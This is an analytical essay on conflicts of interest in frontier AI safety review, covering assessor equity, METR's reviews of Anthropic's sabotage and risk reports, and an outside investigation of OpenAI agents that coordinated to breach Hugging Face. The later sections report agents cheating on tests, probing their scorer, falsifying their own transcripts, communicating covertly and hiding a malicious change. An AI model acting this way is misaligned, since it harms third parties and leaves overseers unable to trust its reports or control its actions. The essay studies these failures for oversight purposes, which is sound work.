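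Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. At least one senior employee was therefore willing to criticise Anthropic in public two months before it sold shares, so equity doesn't silence everyone. Its effect would be much harder to see in ordinary judgements, such as whether to delay a model because of an ambiguous test result.

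### Experiments on self-serving judgement

A stake in the answer can bias people even when they are trying to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their co-authors gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit over a road accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Before the pairs negotiated a settlement, each person guessed what a real judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for a close guess. When participants knew their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. The gap was about $7,000 when they learned their side only after reading. Because everyone read the same file, much of the bias must have arisen during the reading.

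Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied auditors, whose work is closer to safety assessment. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), they asked participants to value a fictional company that was for sale, some as the buyer's auditor and others as the seller's. Participants gave their client a valuation, then privately estimated what impartial experts would say, and were paid for accuracy. The gap between the two sides remained in the private estimates, which suggests that the auditors had not only been pleasing their clients. In an earlier account of this work for the *Harvard Business Review*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) wrote that the private estimates of the sellers' auditors were about 30 per cent higher than those of the buyers' auditors.

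Their article also describes a test in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 per cent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though none of the auditors stood to gain financially from approval.

These experiments have weaknesses as a guide to frontier labs. The sessions were short, nobody's reputation was at risk, and the researchers chose cases where competent people could disagree. An assessor who thinks a mistake might kill her family has a much stronger reason to get the answer right than a student valuing an invented company. But safety evidence is often just as ambiguous as the cases in these experiments. For example, an assessor may have to decide whether a model's false answer shows deception or only confusion.

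Nobody appears to have tested directly whether owning shares changes the judgement of AI safety assessors. A company could easily test part of this by giving its assessors the same transcripts, telling a random half of them that the model was its own and the other half that it was a rival's, and comparing how many transcripts each group called dangerous. A difference could come from loyalty as well as from shares, but the company would have reason to worry about either.

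### A worked example

Suppose an assessor owns $5 million of her employer's shares and finds a fault in a new model (the figures are invented). If she reports it, the company will delay the release and lose 1 per cent of its value, which costs her $50,000. Her report would also lower by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would halve the company's value. The disaster would cost her $2.5 million, so the lower risk is worth $25,000 to her. Counting only her shares, she loses a net $25,000 by reporting the fault.

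In general, if H is her holding, d the share of value lost through the delay, q the reduction in the chance of disaster and L the share of value a disaster would destroy, her gain from reporting is:

H(qL − d)

A larger holding increases the amount of money at stake but does not change which choice pays better. Reporting pays better only if q is greater than d/L, which is two percentage points here.

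Now suppose she plans to sell some of her shares next month, before any disaster is likely. The delay lowers the price she gets, but a later disaster would not reduce what she made from the sale. If the price recovers once the company has fixed the fault and released the model, the delay costs her nothing on the shares she keeps.

| Share of holding she sells next month | Gain from reporting if the price never recovers | Gain from reporting if the price recovers later |
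|---|---|---|
| None | −$25,000 | +$25,000 |
| 10% | −$27,500 | +$17,500 |
| 40% | −$35,000 | −$5,000 |
| All | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |

If the price recovers, an assessor who keeps all her shares gains by reporting, while one who sells more than a third of them loses by it. The second assessor could avoid the loss by delaying her report until after the sale, perhaps by asking for more tests, which would look like diligence.

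Anthropic's rules for selling shares address a different problem, trading on inside information. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading and may sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, many at least 60 days ahead. An assessor bound by these rules who discovers a fault therefore cannot rush to sell before it becomes public. But she knows when her sale will take place, and she benefits if the bad news comes out afterwards.

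The sums in the example are small compared with ordinary movements in a share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $88.30 on their second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so someone with $5 million in shares would have lost about $450,000 overnight. An assessor who can tolerate such a loss might well ignore $25,000, and most people would probably report a serious fault even if it cost them that much. The auditors' experiments suggest a different danger, that she may find the reassuring reading of a transcript a little more convincing without ever calculating what she stands to lose.

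### Long-term holders, charity pledges and outside critics

Defenders of equity pay can reply that shareholders want to avoid disasters too. The example partly supports them, since an assessor who holds her shares for the long term gains by reporting if the price recovers. But a shareholder cannot lose more than her shares are worth, so an accident that kills a million people costs her no more, as a shareholder, than one that only bankrupts the company. If rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, delaying her company's model may do little to lower the overall risk, while the company still bears the full cost of the delay. On one critic's reading, Anthropic's prospectus shows how strong this pressure is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that the company would not slow down on its own and expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research.

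A stock market listing could make it harder for Anthropic to think long term. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argued that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might call Anthropic too slow and too safe, even if Anthropic had made the right decision.

Many of Anthropic's employees have promised to give shares away, which seems to weaken the suspicion that they are protecting their own wealth. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one they donate. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add about $53 billion.

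The pledges are good evidence of these people's motives but may not make them better judges. Suppose the assessor in the example was an early employee and pledges half of her $5 million. With the company's match, her charities would receive $10 million in shares. A 1 per cent fall in the price would then cost her $25,000 and her charities $100,000. If she cares about the charities as much as about herself, she now has $125,000 at stake instead of $50,000, and a much less selfish reason to hope that the fault is not serious. The charities' stake in the share price ends only when they have sold the shares.

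Outside critics also have interests. They need donations, attention or clients, and a frightening result may bring them more of all three. Coxon still owns equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, which might profit if customers left Anthropic. But his warning was about the whole industry, so his equity is weak grounds for suspicion. Some critics may also soon depend on Anthropic's success. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money Anthropic's staff give to charity would go to organisations connected with AI safety research and effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways of doing good.

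Everyone has interests, but employees' shares are a particular concern because they give colleagues the same interest. Nearly everyone who can see a frontier lab's full test records owns shares in the company, so their errors will tend to lean the same way, whereas the moon scientists' biases pulled in different directions.

### Fixed pay, disclosure and recusal

The most direct remedy is to pay safety assessors a fixed salary and have them sell their shares before they take the job. At Anthropic's share price, few people would give up the equity unless the company offered something of similar value, such as cash or a fund of unrelated investments. That would be expensive, but a company that had just raised $81 billion could probably afford it. Fixed pay would remove the influence that grows with the share price, but it would not make the assessors independent, because they would still have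 friends in the company and managers who decided on their promotion.

A less demanding version would let assessors keep their shares but forbid them to sell for several years after a verdict. In the example, this removes the problem of next month's sale, but the assessor would still lose money if a delay permanently lowered the company's value.

A system card could easily disclose the range of the assessors' holdings without naming anyone, and readers could decide how much to discount the verdict. But in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimators guessed high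 suggested about $20 if their conflict of interest was hidden and about $24 if it was disclosed. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. Disclosure is likely to work better when readers can check the evidence themselves, which for a safety claim means the test records.

Recusal, where people with a stake withdraw from the decision, is routine in other fields. American rules forbid accountants to own shares in a company they audit. A frontier lab could not apply such a rule to all its safety work, because if 96 per cent of the staff own more than $1 million in shares, hardly anyone would be left to run the tests. It could let employees with shares run the tests and argue for or against release, and leave the decision to a few people without shares who can read every transcript and question the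 testers. In the lawsuit experiment, people seem to have interpreted ambiguous evidence in their own side's favour as they read it, which is another reason to set the standard for the decision in advance.

Anthropic already has one body designed on this principle, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a group of "financially disinterested trustees" who can generally choose a majority of the board. The trustees oversee the company as a whole and do not sign off on individual safety tests. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, which would give the final decision back to people who own shares.

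## Anthropic's risk reports: review inside the company and by METR

A company can also assign some employees to look for flaws in its safety claims, and let outsiders read the evidence. Anthropic has done both with its risk reports, which describe how much danger it thinks its models pose. METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed these reports in October 2025 and in March, May and October 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but became less satisfied with Anthropic's reasoning.

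### The pilot report and its critics inside Anthropic

Bowman and colleagues wrote the October 2025 pilot sabotage risk report as practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models, would require such a report for any model that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company had already decided that Claude Opus 4, the pilot's main subject, did not cross it. No release depended on the outcome, so the reviewers were under less pressure than they would be if an unfavourable finding could stop one.

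Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own, rather than at a user's request, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the dangers well enough to agree on one. It claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it was doing during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Bowman and his co-authors then considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or distorting a government's decisions, and estimated how far these three claims and the company's safeguards reduced each risk.

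This was a large improvement on the reports that Stein-Perlman had criticised, in which companies listed test scores without explaining why the scores were reassuring. A critic could accept one of Anthropic's claims, reject another, and work out how that affected the conclusion.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find weaknesses in the company's safety work, wrote the internal review. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said the team had access to the same information as the people who wrote the report, checked every fact and analyzed many of the results itself. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. According to Bowman and colleagues, the team and METR both doubted some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements for future reports.

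Anthropic published the internal review, with some redactions, alongside the report. The team that wrote the report did not accept every criticism and chose to publish rather than wait for everyone to agree. Few companies let the public see their employees disagree about safety. At Bell Labs, by contrast, managers' doubts about Schön stayed in internal files while the company praised him in public.

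### What METR could check in 2025

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Bowman said METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic and could ask many parts of the company for information.

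METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm in writing. Several concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic had used this reasoning as part of its evidence about whether a model was planning something harmful, but it is much weaker evidence if training has taught the model to leave such plans out. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the work with both review teams had also supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

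This correction is the best evidence in the series that outside review is useful. Everyone who could have corrected the first answer worked at Anthropic, and the correction came only after an outsider asked a precise question. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company tried to mislead METR.

METR had less success in checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's written replies, to find out whether their accounts would match. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR managed to interview only one employee before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview rules out very little. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much the computation used for its models had grown. The estimate mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus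 4's similarity to older models.

The redactions in the public report were small, and Anthropic marked each one. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from each other. METR thought that most of these details would help competitors or people planning misuse, and that the public lost little by not seeing them. METR could also confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction, which ordinary readers could not check. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the redacted material.

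A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to read METR's review before publication. Both sides informally understood that Anthropic would be checking for leaked secrets, not approving METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

METR agreed that catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was very unlikely. Its main doubt was whether the model might have harmful tendencies that neither its written reasoning nor Anthropic's tests would reveal. An earlier draft of the review contained six significant objections and 17 minor ones, and the published version contained three significant and nine minor. Some of those 12 were new, so METR and Anthropic had settled more than 11 of the original 23.

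All this took about ten weeks. By the time Anthropic published the report and both reviews on 28 October, it had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the report did not cover.

### Two reviews of the report on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected later models to approach its threshold and promised to write sabotage reports on them. On 11 February 2026 it issued the first of these, on Claude Opus 4.6, and again rated the risk very low but not negligible, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

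For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw a draft of the internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. They accepted all five redactions but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself.

Anthropic now had more power over what METR published. It could redact parts of the review or veto all of it. METR used the pre-publication check to reword one minor objection that revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, and it disclosed that it had done so. METR said that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to get rid of general vetoes in future.

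Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if no review had been published. This discourages Anthropic from using a veto. It does less to prevent a reviewer from softening criticism to avoid a veto, which outsiders could not detect. METR's published criticisms were severe enough to make such softening seem unlikely here.

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but had two major objections. First, it doubted that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and because METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR had not looked for cheating in quite the same way both times. Second, METR objected that Anthropic had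 very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at concealed tasks than it was. This information, which was not in the original report, made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

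Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. After reviewing it, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the dropped objections was that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning, one stage of training, as almost the only likely source of dangerous goals. METR kept both major objections and its overall conclusion.

METR published both reviews, and METR (2026) advises readers to use the earlier one because it assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good advice, because if a reviewer published only its review of the corrected version, readers would underestimate how many mistakes the company had made before it got help.

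### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

In February 2026 Anthropic also issued the first of its general risk reports, which it now plans to produce every three to six months. METR reviewed only the section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

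Anthropic's argument depended mainly on the staff survey because its own tests had become too easy to reveal the limits of Opus 4.6. It reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic inferred from this that the model could not fully automate AI research or research in other important fields, and that the risk was therefore very low.

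The count had changed considerably along the way:

| | Likely or already possible | Unlikely | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| After Anthropic questioned the five | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Anthropic had gone back to the five employees who gave worrying answers. It said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, since people often misread survey questions. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, and Anthropic was unlikely to find that out by questioning only the five. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

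The form was a bigger problem. Its most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low, they would still have ticked that box. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for less than 1 per cent or letting people write in any number.

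METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the decision about the threshold, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen 16 employees at random and all had sincerely said no, as many as 17 per cent of the staff might have disagreed, because a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05).

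A larger sample would not help much if employees are poor judges of what a model can do. METR had reason to suspect this from its own 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The experiment is a reason to put little weight on such opinions in either direction. It is not evidence that Anthropic's staff underestimated Claude, because the programmers had overestimated AI.

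Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the work, research might advance fast enough to create the dangers Anthropic was worried about. Employees could still truthfully say that the model was no substitute for a researcher. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument with evidence.

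METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of customer use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

A company cannot use months of public experience with a model to decide whether to release it, because that experience comes only after release. METR had already relied on this kind of evidence in March, when Opus 4.6 had been public for only a few weeks. METR's "low risk" verdict in May therefore did not mean that Anthropic had had good enough reasons in February. The verdict also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

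METR had seen the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of the pace of its own research. Anthropic again held a general veto over METR's review, and this time METR removed nothing from it. Anthropic was expected to correct the count of answers and restore the word "modest", which the report had left out when describing the software improvements in the question, so METR dropped those two objections when it updated its review. It kept the others because Anthropic could answer them only with better evidence.

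### The August report and METR's review in October

Anthropic published its second general risk report in August 2026. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its risk rating from very low to low for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning models that pursue harmful goals where they could do serious damage. It kept its rating for automated research at low, but with less confidence.

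It also revised an earlier judgement about known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after discovering a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. It had missed the gap for eleven months. METR had not reviewed the sections on these weapons in the February report. Nobody can say whether METR would have found the gap, but the episode shows why its agreement about one section does not amount to approval of a whole report. It also shows that a company with access to all its own records can overlook a serious fault for months.

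Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) called some of the new information alarming and said Anthropic had not been obliged to reveal it, but added that this favourable view assumed the company was not hiding the worst. Readers have to make that assumption unless an outsider can examine everything. As thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review.

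Like METR's earlier reviews, its October 2026 review, as summarised in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's repeated agreement about the risk is reassuring about the models, but less so about Anthropic's ability to recognise a dangerous one, since METR objected to the reasoning each time. For a separate METR study that appeared in November, Anthropic left the conclusions to METR but redacted much of the evidence, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

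### Can assigned critics replace a scientific community?

Internal adversarial review has two advantages over scrutiny by outside scientists. First, the reviewers have more information. Anthropic's stress-testing team read the passages that the public could not, and could ask the people who had trained the model what they had done. Second, the reviewers can respond in time to affect the company's decisions. An employee can object to a test before the company runs it, or to an argument before the company releases the model.

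The most obvious weakness is that the employees' careers depend on Anthropic. Ziegler and Hubinger worked for the company whose claims they were attacking, and like most of its staff they had probably received shares. Hubinger has criticised Anthropic in public and kept his job, but some people speak freely only when they leave. Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Weapons scientists at Livermore can criticise a Los Alamos design without resigning, because they work for a different laboratory.

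A company also chooses its own critics, and seldom hires people who think it should not exist. Its reviewers may therefore be good at finding flaws in an argument but still share the argument's basic assumptions. METR's staff reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they come from the same small field and need the company's permission to continue reviewing its work.

The internal reviewers' work may not become public either. Anthropic published their review of the pilot, but METR received the internal reviews of both February 2026 reports as nonpublic evidence. If such reviews stay private, outsiders cannot tell whether the internal critics missed the faults in the staff survey or found them and were ignored, two problems that call for very different remedies.

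In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether assigned criticism works as well as sincere dissent. Each group had either a member who sincerely disagreed or one who had been told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better ideas than any of three versions of the assigned role. In a related study, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had considered the other side, or not taken objections from someone playing a role very seriously.

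The experiments were short discussions among people with no technical evidence to examine, and whether a statistic is false doesn't depend on who points it out. A stress-testing team also isn't quite a devil's advocate, since its members may have taken the job precisely because they are worried. The experiments are a better guide to the ambiguous parts of a safety review, where the critic has to persuade colleagues to take an unwelcome interpretation seriously. They suggest that a company should recruit reviewers who already disagree with it, instead of asking people who agree to argue the other side. For instance, Anthropic could give an outside scientist who has publicly attacked its risk reports the same access as the stress-testing team, and give up any veto over what that person writes.

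Under the safety framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide and may reject the advice. A board committee oversees the process. The group may have more influence than Anthropic's stress-testing team because it is closer to the decision, but its task is to make a recommendation rather than to write the strongest possible criticism. OpenAI's system cards usually give the group's verdict but little of its reasoning. For o3, readers did not learn how the group had dealt with the test results that alarmed Stein-Perlman, or whether any member had disagreed.

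## The Hugging Face investigation: outside reviewers at OpenAI after an incident

METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt with harm that a model might do, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models did actual harm. During a test of their hacking ability, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving each other messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably involved, and said so publicly the next day.

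OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

### How two days became six

On 29 July OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the last question, whether the test itself had contributed. It also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts it supplied came from 7 July or later. Each transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning.

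The reviewers expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and received about 200. The full record of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was. They asked for a broader set, but OpenAI said assembling it would take too long. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the limitations stated and invited them back to ask questions.

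To measure the gap, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the reviewers could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later found three more, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It invited the reviewers back a third time and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board.

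| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | 80, later about 280 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

When the reviewers repeated their test on the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to an exact action and thought they had identified the agent behind six more. With only one miss in 100, they could be 95 per cent confident that the set included the agents that wrote at least 95 per cent of the messages. The overall share was lower because many transcripts had small gaps.

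On the third visit the reviewers also learned that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7 per cent. The false entries they found were small, obvious tests, but if the reviewers had published a report after the second visit, they would have treated all these transcripts as genuine.

Outside reviewers can rarely establish that a company has shown them everything. The reviewers at OpenAI came close because they could check the messages against another record of the same events. But OpenAI had supplied both records, and it could have declined to fill the gap the reviewers found.

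### What OpenAI removed, and what the reviewers changed

Even with the fuller data, the reviewers could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, including, it said, for its own researchers. The reviewers also had far too little time to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software. The reviewers caught this error but expected that they had missed others.

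Under the agreement, the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Almost everything they had learned was non-public, so this right could have given OpenAI editorial control. In practice, the two sides negotiated wording to show where OpenAI had removed something. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The reviewers said that, apart from the redactions they had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

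That statement covers missing information, but OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the reviewers changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they admitted they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They wrote that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive claims.

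Few reviewers are this candid. The admission makes the rest of the report more credible, but readers can't use it to identify which passages to discount.

### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI commented on several drafts of the reviewers' report before publishing its own. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and their assignment did not include checking its claims. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the reviewers' report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

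The reports agree on the main events. Both attribute most of the attack to the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and both found little sign that agents were trying to deceive people rather than automated checks. Both also partly blame impossible tasks in the test, ExploitGym. According to the reviewers, its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The unsolved share may be lower than the developers' estimate because models solved some of the impossible tasks by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how models got their answers.

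OpenAI and the reviewers disagreed in their reports about the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The reviewers concluded that most were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work. Agents worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of starting to exchange messages, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

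To compare the motives, the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The reviewers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap. Still, the reviewers' explanation fits the order of events better, because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them.

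The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. A company can stop models from stealing answers by hiding the answers better. If its models are learning to fool whatever grades their work, it also has to doubt its other test results. OpenAI acknowledged that models had tried to trick the scorer, but presented the attack mainly as a search for solutions.

The reports are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI wrote that no observed attempt to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The reviewers found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them, and guessed that a grader would have read the same kind of transcript. OpenAI's statement and the reviewers' finding could both be true if graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report establishes that they do.

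Readers have only OpenAI's account of the causes in training. The company found that it had accidentally rewarded models for cheating, probing the computers they ran on, and improvising ways to communicate. Its charts show some of this behaviour increasing during training. The explanation is plausible, but the reviewers could not investigate it under the agreement.

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. OpenAI disclosed that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but the reviewers had no mandate to ask why the run continued or whether there were other warnings.

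Readers can verify little of either report. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, complained that OpenAI had included essentially no verbatim reasoning from its models. The reviewers included 30 excerpts that let readers judge a few interpretations, though the reviewers selected the excerpts. The best evidence outside OpenAI's control comes from Hugging Face, which had its own records of the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Those records support the dates in both reports but cannot show what happened inside OpenAI.

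### Why an unpaid reviewer might soften a report

METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 to analyse the transcripts. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need OpenAI's money, but its donors cannot give it access to OpenAI's records. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

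A reviewer can respond to this incentive for unselfish reasons. Suppose she thinks a blunt paragraph would inform readers slightly better about this incident but make the company less likely to call in outsiders after the next one, which might be worse for the public. She may soften the paragraph for that reason, and she may be right. But if all reviewers reason this way, readers will consistently get a milder picture than the evidence supports.

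Companies can also get milder reports without any reviewer softening their findings, by inviting back only reviewers whose previous reports they found acceptable. Blunter reviewers would gradually disappear from the field, though those who remained could all be sincere.

OpenAI called the outside investigation independent when it announced the two reports. A commenter on a forum copy of the reviewers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that no other industry would call it that, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the reviewers return twice when their data proved inadequate.

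The first reader is right about the terms, but the reviewers still showed independence. They published an account of the motive that differed from OpenAI's and revealed how little of the activity the earlier data had covered. In a personal essay that week, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities. So OpenAI had not shut them out, either because it accepts criticism or because they had been tactful enough in August.

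### Investigators who do not need an invitation

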